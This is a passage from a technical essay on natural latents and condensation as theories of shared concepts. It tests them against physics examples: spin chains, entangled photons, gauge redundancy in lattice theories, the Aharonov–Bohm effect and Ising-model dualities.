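Locality does help if the number of steps is small compared with the size of the parts and the gap between them. Imagine a long row of cells and relabel it in layers. In each layer, pair up some neighbouring cells and apply any invertible relabelling to each pair. After d layers, the new contents of a cell depend only on old cells at most d places away, and the same is true in reverse. Suppose that a latent meets slightly stronger conditions than usual:

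- It still mediates when both parts grow by d cells at each edge.
- Either part still determines it after losing d cells at each edge.

The latent is then also natural over the relabelled parts. Mediation still holds because each relabelled part is a function of the enlarged old part. Redundancy still holds because each relabelled part determines the shrunken old part. The temperature of a gas passes this test easily if the chunks are large and well separated. The two-bit example fails because each part is a single cell, so removing the edges leaves nothing.

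This argument assumes we know which cells are neighbours. If we didn't, we might use the dynamics to choose variables in which the energy involves only neighbours. But the energy of the five-spin row is local both in the spins and in the list of agreements, so locality doesn't determine which to use. Adding a magnetic field that gives each spin extra energy when it points down would favour the spins. The field contributes a separate term for each spin, but in the list the direction of the fifth spin depends on all five variables, so the energy is no longer local there.

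In this toy model, most energy rules behave like the one with the field. The rules have ten adjustable numbers: a field strength for each of the five spins, an energy for each of the four neighbouring pairs, and a constant. Each relabelling of the row's 32 states either keeps the energy local for every choice of these numbers or does so only when they satisfy some exact equation. The list of agreements, for instance, keeps the energy local only if the fields on the third, fourth and fifth spins are zero. There are finitely many relabellings, so ten numbers picked at random will almost certainly satisfy none of these equations.

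That leaves the relabellings that work for every choice of the ten numbers. Some are harmless, such as swapping one spin's up and down labels, but one at each end of the row mixes parts. If you replace the first spin with whether it agrees with the second, the first spin's field becomes a pair energy and the pair energy becomes a field. This is the same relabelling as in the two-bit example. It crosses only one boundary, so it would be a problem if each part were a single spin, but not if the parts were larger and had a gap between them.

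Wentworth's reply therefore works well for large, separated regions under typical dynamics. The exceptions are special Hamiltonians that are local in two different sets of variables, as in some physical dualities. Gauge theories raise a separate difficulty because they don't always split cleanly into regions. Locality also doesn't determine how to group the variables. In the example of the two boxes of gas, we can separate now from later or left from right. Both divisions respect the structure of space and time, but they give different latents.

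Physicists who study the branches of a quantum wavefunction (roughly, its separate classical-looking histories) face the same choice. Several also rely on space to make it. They look for a division into branches that stays the same under any operation within one patch of space, but not necessarily under operations that mix patches.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, a rival theory of shared concepts, removes part of this dependence. The post *Condensation* introduces it with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and a clerk answers them from a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. The clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions, and the only thing to minimize is the total amount of text fetched.

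In the mathematical version, the questions become "given variables" and the notebooks become latents. The quantity to minimize is the entropy of the latents fetched. If a visitor's questions require both a general notebook and a more specific one, the clerk can use the first to decode the second, so the specific notebook only has to contain what the general one leaves out. This entropy can never be lower than the joint entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every set of questions.

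The first ticket table gives a small example. One set of notebooks has a notebook for parity, tagged with both tickets, and one for each ticket's remaining details. The other set simply has one complete notebook per ticket. The costs in bits are:

| Question | Parity in its own notebook | One notebook per ticket | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left ticket | 1.92 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| Right ticket | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
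| Both tickets | 2.85 | 3.82 | 2.85 |

If each ticket has its own notebook, a clerk who needs both reads the parity twice, which wastes 0.97 bits. Filing the parity separately gives a perfect condensation.

With two given variables, a perfect condensation exists exactly when a natural latent does. In a perfect condensation, the shared and left notebooks together have no more entropy than the left ticket, so the left ticket determines both. The right ticket likewise determines the shared notebook, so redundancy holds. Reaching the minimum for both tickets also requires the two private notebooks to be independent given the shared one, which is mediation.

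Condensation becomes more useful with more than two variables because it can have many latents at once. Eisenstat's objectivity theorem covers any two perfect condensations of the same given variables. If we choose any set of tags and, in each condensation, collect every notebook that has all of them, the two collections determine each other. In the approximate version, some information may end up in notebooks with similar tags, and the theorem limits how much the two collections can differ.

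Work in 2026 connected this theory to natural latents in both directions. You can build a condensation from a natural latent by tagging it with all the observables and giving each observable its own private latent. If the natural latent is approximate, this at most doubles the error. Conversely, for any set of observables in a condensation, the latents tagged with at least two of them together mediate and satisfy weak redundancy. These latents give an ordinary natural latent if the observables share almost nothing beyond what is in the latents tagged with all of them. The uniqueness theorem for natural latents then follows as a special case of the objectivity theorem.

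With condensation, Alice and Bob no longer have to choose a grouping in advance for the two boxes of gas. The four observations are four given variables. One notebook contains the left temperature and has tags for the left box now and later. Another does the same for the right box. For any grouping in the earlier table, you can find the natural latent by taking the notebooks with tags on both sides of the grouping.

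They still have to choose the given variables. In the two-bit example with a perfect copy, a condensation of s1 and s2 puts 1 bit in the shared notebook. A condensation of t1 and t2 leaves the shared notebook empty and puts the bit in a private notebook for t1. Both condensations are perfect, but the objectivity theorem doesn't apply across them because their given variables differ.

The choice can even determine whether a perfect condensation exists. *Condensation* notes that some sets of variables don't have one, even approximately. For example, suppose two variables are independent fair coins and a third records whether they match. Any two of these variables are independent, so no shared notebook can help. The three private notebooks contain 1 bit each, although the three variables together have an entropy of only 2 bits. If we replace the third variable with a check on whether it correctly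 records the match, the result is always yes, so its notebook is empty and the condensation is perfect.

Supporters of condensation acknowledge that it depends on this choice. *Condensation* explains that Eisenstat avoided the term "observable variables" because "factoring our observations into variables is already putting a conceptual frame on them." The given variables may be questions the agents care about or concepts they already have, and they need not be directly observable. *condensation and relevance* (2026), a later post by the same writer, describes both theories as starting from a few variables that the agents already share, such as the readings of scientific instruments. A footnote adds that the agents need to agree that these variables exist, but need not agree on every question about them.

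According to *Condensation*, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests a universally correct way to represent the world. He prefers to look for what agents have in common without assuming that one representation is correct. But *Condensation* points out that his own mathematics also picks out a correct set of latents, up to isomorphism, whenever its conditions hold. In both theories, which latents are correct depends on the starting variables.

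### Quantum quantities and recorded outcomes

In quantum physics, some quantities can't serve as observables together, because the uniqueness theorem needs a single joint distribution P(X1, X2). Quantum theory provides one only for quantities that commute, which roughly means that measuring one doesn't disturb the other. A particle's position and momentum, for example, don't commute. For some quantities that don't commute, no joint distribution could match the theory's predictions.

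Pairs of entangled photons are a textbook example. Send one photon to a polarising filter on the left and the other to a filter on the right, and record whether each passes. For a suitable entangled state, the two results agree with probability cos²(a − b), where a and b are the angles of the filters. Let the left filter be at 0° or 45°, and the right one at 22.5° or −22.5°. The probabilities of agreement are:

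| | Right at 22.5° | Right at −22.5° |
|---|---|---|
| **Left at 0°** | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| **Left at 45°** | 85.4% | 14.6% |

Suppose that all four possible results had a joint distribution, as if each photon carried an answer for both settings of its filter. Consider this chain of results:

1. Left at 45° and right at 22.5° differ 14.6% of the time.
2. Right at 22.5° and left at 0° differ 14.6% of the time.
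3. Left at 0° and right at −22.5° differ 14.6% of the time.

If none of these pairs differ, the first and last results in the chain must agree. So left at 45° and right at −22.5° can differ in at most 3 × 14.6%, or about 44%, of cases. Quantum theory predicts that they differ in 85.4% of cases. No joint distribution of the four results can match these predictions, so X1 can't stand for "everything the left photon would do".

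An observed variable can stand for what an instrument recorded. Suppose two entangled photons each meet a polarizing filter. If both filters are at 0°, the photons either both pass or are both blocked, with equal probability. This shared result is a natural latent with 1 bit of information. The same is true if both filters are at 45°. But if Alice only uses filters at 0° and Bob only uses filters at 45°, quantum theory gives no joint distribution for their results on the same pair of photons. The entropy of her latent given his is therefore undefined, so we can't use the uniqueness theorem to compare the two latents.

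Alice and Bob could instead agree to include the settings in the record. On each side, a coin toss chooses between the two angles in the table, and each part consists of the setting and the result. This gives one ordinary joint distribution over 16 combinations. All 16 are possible and the results are correlated, so there is no exact natural latent.

Everyday quantities cause less trouble because the environment contains many records of them. Light scattered from an instrument's pointer carries information about the pointer's position to many places, so different observers can read different records and agree. Research on "quantum Darwinism" uses this redundancy to explain why some quantum variables behave classically and look objective.

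## Testing whether a gauge-dependent quantity is redundant

Instrument readings don't change when a physicist redescribes the same situation in another gauge. Suppose that every observable in X1 and X2 is gauge-invariant, and that X1 determines a latent Λ = f(X1). A gauge transformation doesn't change X1, so it doesn't change f(X1) either. Any latent that X1 or X2 determines must therefore be gauge-invariant.

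The electric potential at a point fails this test. Even a complete record of the electric and magnetic fields in the left half of a room allows infinitely many values of the potential there. Unless Alice adopts a convention that picks one, H(Λ | X1) is greater than zero, so the potential is not redundant.

### A gauge label with eight values

A constructed example puts a number on the failure. A system is in one of two physical states with equal probability, and an instrument on the left and another on the right both show which one. Call this bit O, because each physical state corresponds to one orbit. Alice's theory has eight descriptions of each state, which gauge transformations turn into one another. Her model therefore also contains a gauge label G, which is equally likely to have any of eight values, whatever O is. Here is how O and the pair (O, G) do on each test, in bits:

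| Test | O alone | The pair (O, G) |
|---|---|---|
| **Mediation:** I(X1; X2 given Λ) | 0 | 0 |
| **Redundancy:** H(Λ given X1), and the same for X2 | 0 | 3 |
| **Stochastic test:** I(Λ; X2 given X1), and the reverse | 0 | 0 |

The pair mediates because it includes O, which determines both readings. It misses redundancy by 3 bits because a reading reveals O but leaves all eight values of G equally likely, and log₂ 8 = 3. It still passes the looser stochastic test because the right instrument repeats the left one, so Alice learns no more about the pair from reading both than from reading one.

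O is a natural latent, and the pair determines it, since Alice can simply ignore G. But O doesn't determine the pair. The same holds for any gauge-redundant model that mediates: it determines the natural latent, if there is one, but the natural latent doesn't determine the gauge labels. The label behaves like the private coin toss that Alice added to parity, and putting the pair in standard form removes it in the same way. (When the conditions hold only approximately, removing such noise adds a bounded amount of error.)

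The 3 bits measure how many labels Alice uses for each state. If she used 1,024 labels per state instead of eight, the pair would miss redundancy by 10 bits, although nothing physical would have changed.

### Fixing the gauge

The argument depends on G varying freely. Suppose Alice adopts the convention that G is 3 when O is 0 and 5 when O is 1. G is then a function of the orbit, so either instrument determines it, and the pair (O, G) is isomorphic to O. G itself becomes a natural latent, because 3 and 5 are just new names for the two physical states.

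Physicists do the same thing when they fix a gauge. If an electrician sets the negative terminal of a battery to 0 volts, the label on the positive terminal equals the voltage difference between the terminals, which a voltmeter can measure. *Gauging the Boundary in Field-space* (2019) states that "a gauge-fixed system is a gauge-invariant system." So the reason a free potential fails redundancy doesn't apply to a gauge-fixed one.

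The potential can also fail to be redundant because a convention makes it a function of the whole orbit, while redundancy requires it to be a function of each part. *Remarks on entanglement entropy for gauge fields* (Casini, Huerta and Rosabal, 2013) explains how this can happen in lattice gauge theory, which replaces space with a grid of nodes joined by links. Each link carries a variable, and a gauge transformation at a node changes the variables on all the links that meet there.

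You can set a link's variable to 1 by using up the gauge freedom at one of its ends. But you can't do this for every link in a closed loop, because gauge transformations don't change the product of the variables around a loop (in theories like electromagnetism, where the order of multiplication doesn't matter). The links you fix must therefore form a tree, which can branch but contains no loops. Once the tree is as large as possible, each remaining link's variable equals the product around the loop that the link forms with the tree. That loop may be very long, so a link in the left part of the grid can depend on links far outside that part, in which case the observables on the left don't determine its variable.

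### Gauge-invariant quantities that fail

It would be convenient if the natural latent contained exactly the gauge-invariant quantities, but many of them also fail redundancy. The smallest lattice with a loop shows why. Take two nodes joined by a left link and a right link, each with the value +1 or −1. A gauge transformation at either node flips both links. There are four configurations:

| Left link | Right link | Loop product |
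|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |

The first two rows form one orbit, and the last two form the other. The loop product is gauge-invariant because flipping both links leaves it unchanged. If the two members of each orbit are equally likely, each link is +1 half the time whatever the product is, so Alice would learn nothing about the product even if she could read one link directly. If the two orbits are also equally likely, the product fails the redundancy condition by one bit.

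The same structure appears in the Aharonov–Bohm effect. A long coil confines a magnetic field to its interior, and a beam of electrons splits, passes on both sides of the coil and recombines. The electrons travel only where the field is zero, but the pattern they form depends on the magnetic flux inside the coil. A flux of about 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ webers shifts one half of the beam by half a cycle relative to the other, so bright bands become dark. This flux corresponds to a loop product of −1, and zero flux to +1.

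If X1 and X2 are the fields in the left and right halves of the ring-shaped region around the coil, both are zero whatever the flux is. Dewar (2017), in *Sophistication about Symmetries*, makes the general point using holonomies, the continuous version of loop products. In a region with a hole, two states can have the same fields everywhere but different holonomies. Dewar describes this as the essential kernel of the Aharonov–Bohm effect.

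The loop product becomes redundant if we divide the system so that each part contains an entire loop. Suppose X1 is the result of one complete interference experiment around the coil, and X2 is the result of another one higher up. Both patterns depend on the same flux, so we can determine the flux from either one, up to whole multiples of about 4.14 × 10⁻¹⁵ webers, which leave the pattern unchanged.

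### Charge inside two shells

Electric charge is redundant over a similar pair of parts. By Gauss's law, the electric flux through a closed surface is proportional to the charge inside. If a charge of 1 nanocoulomb sits at the centre of two concentric shells, with radii of 10 and 20 centimetres and no charge between them, the field is about 899 volts per metre at the inner shell and 225 at the outer one. But the outer shell has four times the area, so the flux through each is about 113 volt-metres.

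Let X1 be the field over the whole inner shell and X2 the field over the whole outer shell. Each determines the charge, so the charge is redundant. If the charge always sits at the centre, its size fixes both fields, so it also mediates between them and is a natural latent. If it might sit off-centre, both fields also reveal the direction of the offset, so they remain correlated even given the size of the charge, which therefore doesn't mediate. If there are no charges outside the inner shell, the complete static field on either shell determines the field on the other. The natural latent is then the whole field pattern, of which the charge is only one feature.

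### The direction of a magnet

A quantity can change under a symmetry and still be redundant. Below a certain temperature, the atomic spins in a piece of iron tend to line up within a region. Rotating all of them by the same angle costs no energy, so the laws don't favour any direction. But the direction in which the spins have lined up is visible throughout the region. It is like the colour of a bicycle, which is Wentworth and Lorell's example of redundancy. Any small patch of a photograph of the bicycle reveals its colour.

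In a simple constructed model, the direction is either up or down, and each spin independently points that way with 60% probability. If each part contains 1,001 spins, a majority vote within a part gives the wrong direction less than once in ten billion cases. The direction also mediates between the parts, because the spins are independent once you know it. So the direction is very close to an exact natural latent, even though flipping every spin reverses it.

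The gauge argument doesn't exclude the direction of magnetization, because flipping every spin changes the observables too. A compass beside the iron would detect the flip. If the only observables were whether spins within the same part agree, the flip would change none of them, and neither part would determine the direction.

The magnet has a global symmetry, which acts on every spin in the same way. A gauge symmetry on a lattice is local, so you can transform one node and leave the rest alone. Elitzur proved in 1975 that a local gauge symmetry can't produce anything like the magnet's direction. If you apply a slight bias towards one direction in a large magnet and then gradually remove it, the spins stay lined up. But if you bias a gauge-variant quantity in the same way in a gauge theory, without fixing the gauge, the average of any local quantity with no gauge-invariant part returns to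 zero as you remove the bias, however large the system is.

The difference depends on how many variables must change together. A slight bias acts on every spin in a magnet, so its total effect grows with the magnet's size. A gauge transformation at one node changes only the few links that meet there. It requires no energy, and the bias on so few links is too weak to prevent it.

When links take the values +1 and −1, a transformation at one of a link's end nodes flips that link, leaves every link that doesn't touch the node unchanged, and gives an equally likely configuration. So if part of the lattice contains no links that touch the node, the flipped link is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the values in that part. The link's value is therefore not redundant across distant parts of the lattice, unlike a magnet's direction, which can be inferred from a distant spin.

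### Two regions that share a boundary

The lattice examples so far have used classical probabilities. In a quantum lattice of ordinary spins, you can combine any state of the left region with any state of the right one. Physicists say that such states factor into regions. Donnelly (2014), in *Entanglement entropy and nonabelian gauge symmetry*, points out that the physical states of a gauge theory do not factor this way.

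Gauss's law is the obstacle to dividing a lattice gauge theory into separate regions. Consider a theory in which each link either carries a line of electric flux or doesn't. Without charges, an even number of lines must meet at every node, so the lines form closed loops. *Entanglement entropy in lattice gauge theories* (2008) explains that a loop crossing the boundary between two regions belongs to both, and that this obstacle comes from the structure of the theory rather than its dynamics.

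Suppose four links cross the boundary. An even number of them must carry flux, which allows eight patterns: one in which no links carry flux, six in which two do, and one in which all four do. If the regions were separate systems, each could have any of the eight patterns, giving 64 combinations. But the flux that leaves one region enters the other, so both sides must have the same pattern, and only eight combinations are possible.

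Either region determines this pattern. At a node where three links lie inside the left region and one crosses the boundary, the flux on the three inner links determines the flux on the fourth. The pattern is therefore redundant. If all eight patterns are equally likely, it carries 3 bits.

The pattern can be treated as an ordinary observable in quantum theory. Quantities in one region commute with those in the other, and the boundary flux belongs to both regions, so it commutes with every gauge-invariant quantity in either. Casini and colleagues describe the flux as part of the "center" of each region's algebra, the set of quantities in the algebra that commute with all the others.

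The boundary flux is a natural latent only if it also mediates, which means that no correlation may remain once you know the pattern. Donnelly (2011), in *Decomposition of entanglement entropy in lattice gauge theory*, derives a formula that separates out this remaining correlation. He cuts each boundary link in two and adds a node at the cut, where he doesn't require gauge invariance. The states of this enlarged system do factor, so he can calculate the entropy of one region. It has three terms:

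- The uncertainty about the flux pattern on the boundary.
- A term that appears only in non-abelian theories, in which the order of gauge transformations matters. It also depends only on what happens at the boundary.
- The average entropy that remains within each flux pattern.

If the whole lattice is in a pure state, one specified as completely as quantum theory allows, the last term is zero exactly when the two regions are uncorrelated within each flux pattern.

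It is exactly zero in one family of states, which are superpositions of different arrangements of flux lines. Each arrangement has weight e^(−αL/2), where L is the total length of the lines and α is an adjustable number. The total length is the sum of the lengths on the left, on the right and crossing the boundary, so the weight is a product of one factor for each. Once you know which of the links crossing the boundary carry flux, the left factor doesn't depend on anything on the right, so the flux on those links mediates between the two sides.

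Donnelly also considers the lowest-energy state of a non-abelian theory at strong coupling. The remaining correlation is zero at the lowest order of approximation at which the boundary terms appear. He expects this correlation to contribute at higher orders, so the flux would mediate only approximately.

Whether the flux appears at all depends on which boundary quantities you assign to each region. Casini and colleagues compare three choices, using a state in which all allowed flux patterns are equally likely. For a square region with one boundary and 12 boundary links, their formulas imply:

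| Boundary quantities in each region | What both regions can read | Entropy of the region |
|---|---|---|
| **Electric choice:** flux on the boundary links | The flux pattern | 11 bits |
| **Magnetic choice:** loop products along the boundary, but no flux there | A loop product that is always +1 | 0 |
| **Boundary gauge fixing:** all quantities except the flux on a tree of boundary links | Nothing | 0 |

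With the electric choice, the flux pattern is a natural latent of 11 bits. With the other choices, the natural latent is a constant. *On the definition of entanglement entropy in lattice gauge theories* (2015) advises against fixing the gauge at the boundary points, but Casini and colleagues treat it as one of several permissible choices. Both positions are compatible with the uniqueness theorem, because two agents who make different choices have different observables.

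The disagreement matters less for regions with a gap between them. In the equal-pattern state, separated regions are uncorrelated, so the 11-bit latent exists only when the regions touch. It fails the robustness test that the temperature of a gas passes, because neither region determines it after losing a few cells at the edge.

For more realistic theories, Casini and colleagues argue that the boundary convention stops affecting mutual information as the lattice spacing shrinks to zero. Mutual information cannot decrease when a region gains observables. Each convention includes every observable in a slightly smaller region and none outside a slightly larger one, so its mutual information lies between the values for those two regions. These values converge as the spacing shrinks. *Entanglement entropy of a Maxwell field on the sphere* (2015) relies on the same result for electromagnetism and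 finds that the boundary flux's contribution to mutual information seems to vanish in this limit. Two agents who leave a gap between their regions would therefore agree on how much information the regions share, whichever convention they use.

### Gauge variables as handles

If natural latents leave out gauge-variant quantities, they may leave out something necessary to physics. *Why Gauge?* (Rovelli, 2013) argues that gauge is more than mathematical redundancy because gauge-variant quantities, which it calls "handles", describe how systems couple to one another. E and B are gauge-invariant and completely describe the electromagnetic field on its own, but the usual term for the field's interaction with an electron contains the gauge-variant potential instead.

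The interaction as a whole is still gauge-invariant. *The Meaning and Facets of ‘Symmetry’ in Physics* (2026) explains that the electromagnetic interaction combines a gauge-variant potential with a gauge-invariant current, and that the total is invariant because charge is conserved. In the theories of the strong and weak forces, the current is gauge-variant too.

Rovelli illustrates his argument with two fleets of spaceships on a line. The ships in a fleet can measure only their distances from one another, so moving the whole fleet changes nothing they can observe. A fleet of N ships has N − 1 independent distances, and a fleet of M ships has M − 1. When the fleets meet, the combined system has N + M − 1 independent distances, one more than the two fleets had separately, because it also includes the gap between the fleets.

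For example, one fleet might have ships at 0, 2 and 5 kilometres, and another might have ships at 9 and 13. Neighbouring ships are 2 and 3 kilometres apart in the first fleet and 4 in the second, and the gap between the fleets is 4. If the first fleet moves forward by 1 kilometre, the distances within each fleet stay the same, but the gap shrinks to 3. The internal distances therefore don't determine the gap, although it is the difference between two gauge-variant positions.

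Suppose Alice answers Rovelli by adding the second fleet to her observables. What happens to the gap depends on who measures it:

- If X1 and X2 contain only the distances within each fleet, neither part determines the gap.
- If one fleet has radar, the gap becomes part of X1, but X2 still doesn't determine it (unless it happens to be correlated with the second fleet's internal distances).
- If both fleets have radar, both parts contain the gap, and it is redundant.

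In all three cases, the positions of individual ships remain gauge-variant, because moving all five ships together changes no measurement. The original argument therefore still holds after we enlarge the set of observables. Rovelli accepts that we can always enlarge a system in this way, at least outside quantum theory, but he objects that restricting ourselves to invariants misses the relational structure that makes the enlargement necessary.

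This complaint applies to natural latents too. Suppose that before the fleets meet, Alice divides the first fleet into two parts and finds a natural latent over them, which contains nothing about where the fleet is. When the second fleet arrives, she needs new observables and may need a new latent. She can describe the meeting by adding a single term for the gap if her model includes the ships' positions, but she has to add a new variable if she has kept only the internal distances. So she has a practical reason to keep gauge variables in her model, even though they can't be part of a natural latent.

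Rovelli also argues that instruments can measure gauge variables, meaning that an instrument may couple to one and produce a number that the system's own dynamics can't predict. His main example is a clock reading. In the earlier example of a circuit raised by 100 volts, two voltmeters connected to the earth would both read 100 volts, so the reading would be redundant. They would be measuring the circuit's voltage relative to the earth, which is a gauge-invariant quantity of the circuit and the earth together.

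Rovelli (2020) makes the same point about regions of space in *Gauge is more than mathematical redundancy*. If you split a lattice in two, you lose the loops that cross the boundary, so the loops that lie entirely within one region or the other contain less information than the loops of the whole lattice. The two-link ring is an extreme case, since its only loop crosses between the parts. Redundancy requires each part to contain the information by itself, so a natural latent omits relations that exist only between the parts.

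### Reduction and sophistication

Philosophers have two main proposals for removing gauge redundancy from a theory. Reduction replaces the theory with one that has only invariant quantities. Sophistication, which Dewar defends, keeps all the descriptions but treats symmetry-related ones as isomorphic, so that they represent the same situation.

Dewar's simplest example is a theory of gloves, in which every object is either left-handed or right-handed. Swapping "left" and "right" throughout gives another acceptable description. A reduced theory includes only whether two gloves match. A sophisticated theory still sorts the gloves into two classes, but there is no fact about which class in one possible world corresponds to which in another.

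Dewar thinks that philosophers have relied too heavily on reduction. Reduction requires a complete set of invariants, so that any two models that agree on all of them differ only by a symmetry. It also requires laws for those invariants, which can be hard to find. In a region with holes, for instance, the electric and magnetic fields are not a complete set. The holonomies are a complete set, but it may not be possible to write down neat equations for them.

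Reduction can also force a theory to assume what it could previously explain. If gloves match when they have the same handedness, then glove A must match C whenever A matches B and B matches C. The reduced theory, which leaves out handedness, has to assume this as a law. Similarly, a static electric field has no curl because it is defined as the gradient of a potential. Without the potential, the absence of curl becomes a separate law.

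Sophistication faces the opposite objection, that it is too easy, because a physicist could simply declare symmetry-related models isomorphic. *Why gauge?* (2022), which shares Rovelli's title, reports Martens and Read's worry that this gets sophistication "on the cheap" if nobody explains what the models have in common. *Same-diff?* (2021) distinguishes two approaches. One starts from the symmetry and takes whatever it leaves unchanged to be the real structure. The other specifies the structure first and derives the symmetry from it, so the isomorphism is not merely declared.

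The two proposals may not be very different. Dewar shows that in typical cases the reduced and sophisticated theories are mathematically equivalent to each other, but not to the original theory. *Symmetries as Isomorphisms* (2024) argues that, once gauge symmetries count as isomorphisms, the two don't differ in how much surplus structure they have. *We Have Never Been Sophisticated* (2025) also finds no interesting difference between them in Dewar's example, but distinguishes both from symplectic reduction, which builds a new space of states in which each orbit becomes a single point.

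Finding a natural latent is most like symplectic reduction. In the example with eight gauge labels, reduction would turn the 16 descriptions into two points, one for each value of O, and the natural latent also has two values. A sophisticated theory would instead keep all 16 descriptions and treat the eight that share each value of O as isomorphic.

But a natural latent usually leaves out much more than a reduced theory does. Suppose a factory makes only left gloves on some days and only right gloves on others, and it sends two shops a box each from the same day's production. If the staff can tell left from right, handedness is a natural latent over the two boxes. If they can only check whether gloves in the same box match, each shop finds that all of its gloves match, which would be true on any day, so the natural latent is a constant. A reduced theory of all the gloves would still include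 the fact that the gloves in one box match those in the other. The natural latent omits this fact for the same reason it omits the loop product and the gap between the fleets. It also leaves out any invariant that only one part records, and it doesn't come with laws.

With isomorphic latents, Alice can write "left" where Bob writes 0, but each value still corresponds to a definite set of observations on which they agree. If the staff can tell left from right, Alice's "left" and Bob's 0 refer to the same gloves on every day the factory runs. In Dewar's sophisticated theory, nothing fixes such a correspondence from one possible world to another, so isomorphic latents are not a form of sophistication, even though both allow relabeling.

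Neither agent has to remove gauge variables from their own model. As long as Alice's model mediates, she can keep the potential and use it to explain why a static field has no curl.

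## Testing whether two dual theories share a latent

A gauge transformation never changes an instrument reading, so it leaves X1 and X2 alone. A duality can be more disruptive. Its dictionary may turn a quantity at one place in Alice's theory into a combination of quantities from all over Bob's, and then the parts that seem obvious to Alice don't match the parts that seem obvious to Bob. The following procedure tests for this. It doesn't come from the literature on duality, but simply applies the uniqueness theorem and the earlier result about relabelling inside a part:

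1. Write down the dictionary. For each quantity in Alice's X1 and X2, find the matching quantity in Bob's theory.
2. Check whether the dictionary sends each part to one part. If Alice's left part and Bob's left part determine each other, and so do the right parts, the duality only relabels inside the parts. Alice and Bob then find the same natural latent, or both find that there is none.
3. If the dictionary mixes the parts, ask whether Alice and Bob still share a set of instrument readings, already divided into X1 and X2. If so, apply the theorem to those readings instead of to either theory's own variables.
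4. If they share no such readings, the theorem can't compare their latents.

Some dualities pass at step 2. In empty space, Maxwell's equations keep their form if you replace the electric field E with cB and cB with −E, where B is the magnetic field and c is the speed of light. An electric field of 300 volts per metre becomes a magnetic field of 1 microtesla at the same point, in the opposite direction. The dictionary works separately at each point, so it never mixes two regions. Any natural latent over the fields in those regions is therefore the same in both descriptions.

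### A chain of ten spins

The Ising chain, a standard model of magnetism, fails at step 2. It is a row of spins, each up or down, in which neighbours tend to agree. The coupling K measures the strength of this tendency relative to thermal noise, and a pair of neighbours is e^(2K) times as likely to agree as to disagree. In a chain of ten spins with K = 4 and no external magnetic field, this ratio is e⁸, or about 2,981, so each neighbouring pair disagrees with probability 0.000335.

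Let X1 be the first spin and X2 the last. They differ if an odd number of the nine neighbouring pairs disagree, which has a probability of

(1 − (tanh 4)⁹) / 2 ≈ 0.003.

The first spin is therefore a good approximate natural latent. It mediates exactly because it is the whole of X1, and knowing the last spin leaves only about 0.03 bits of uncertainty about it. The two ends share about 0.97 bits of information, which is essentially the direction the chain points.

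Now describe the chain by its list of agreements, as with the five-spin row in the introduction. Without an external field, the nine entries are independent of one another. If Bob takes the first entry as his left part and the last as his right part, the parts share no information, and his natural latent is a constant. (The two entries do match 99.93% of the time, even more often than the end spins do. But this is only because nearly every entry is "agree", and learning one entry doesn't help you guess the other.)

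As before, the list also omits the overall sign, which accounts for 1 of the chain's 1.04 bits of entropy at this coupling.

Bob can restore the sign by adding the first spin to his list. Each theorist can then translate any complete state into the other's variables, but Bob's ten variables are still independent, so no two separate groups of them share any information. He needs all ten to rebuild the last spin, so Alice's right part, translated into his variables, depends on all of them. This is the earlier two-bit example with a longer row, and using wider parts with a gap between them no longer helps.

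### Order and disorder in two dimensions

In a long enough chain, even rare disagreements between neighboring spins add up, and the two ends become nearly uncorrelated. At K = 4 this takes a few thousand spins. A cold magnet on a square lattice can keep a common direction at any size, because reversing an island of spins creates disagreements all along its boundary. Hendrik Kramers and Gregory Wannier discovered in 1941 that this cold, ordered lattice has a hot, disordered dual. Rickles (2014), in *Dual Theories*, lists the exchange of order and disorder among the dualities that seem to relate very different worlds.

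The duality comes from counting closed loops. If you draw a wall between every pair of neighbours that disagree, the walls form closed loops, and each unit of wall multiplies an arrangement's probability weight by e^(−2K). The total weight of a hot lattice with coupling K* can also be expanded as a sum over closed loops, each unit of which contributes a factor of tanh K*. The two sums match when

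tanh K* = e^(−2K).

A cold lattice with K = 0.6 therefore has a hot dual with K* ≈ 0.31. K and K* are equal at about 0.44, where the lattice changes from disordered to ordered.

The cold and hot lattices have very different natural latents. In the cold lattice, two spins disagree only about 2.6% of the time, however far apart they are. For two large, distant patches, the direction of magnetization is close to a 1-bit natural latent, as it was for the piece of iron. In the hot lattice, the correlation between spins shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every 1.7 lattice spacings. Two patches 50 spacings apart are practically independent, so their natural latent is a constant.

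The dictionary shows how both can be right. Suppose Bob uses the hot theory and wants the average of the product of two distant cold spins. He draws a path from one to the other, reverses the coupling of every hot bond that the path crosses, and divides the new total weight by the old one. This ratio is the average he wants. At K = 0.6 it is about 0.95, however long the path is. So a comparison between two small patches of the cold lattice becomes a property of an entire path in the hot one.

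This version of the duality translates only totals and averages, so it doesn't match individual hot arrangements with individual cold ones. A quantum version, for a row of spins in a transverse magnetic field, does match individual quantities. There too, the product of two distant spins becomes a product of dual quantities, one for each gap between neighboring spins along the row from one to the other.

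### Keeping the readings fixed

The two theorists can still have something in common if they fail at step 2. If each end of the earlier ten-spin chain has a detector that prints "up" or "down", Alice explains the printouts as the first and last spins. Bob, who uses the first spin and the list of agreements, explains the left printout as his first variable and the right one as that variable reversed once for each disagreement. They agree on which printout is which and that the two will differ 0.3% of the time, so the uniqueness theorem applies to the printouts.

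Alice might use the fifth spin as her latent, since the two ends are independent once it is known. Bob might use the first spin. Both latents mediate between the printouts, so both must determine the approximate natural latent with little error. Alice's fifth spin differs from the left printout in only about one in 750 cases, and Bob's first spin never differs from it. With these choices of latent, the two theories share an approximate natural latent despite their differences.

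Bob can't leave out the sign, though. Even if he knows the entire list of agreements, the left printout still has two equally likely values, and whichever it takes determines the right printout. One bit of correlation remains, so the list alone doesn't mediate. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the list, and Bob can't recover the chain's direction from it.

Other detectors give other answers, which are again the same for both theorists:

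| Left detector | Right detector | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| First spin | Last spin | The common direction, about 1 bit |
| Whether the first two spins agree | Whether the last two spins agree | A constant |
| First spin | Whether the last two spins agree | A constant |

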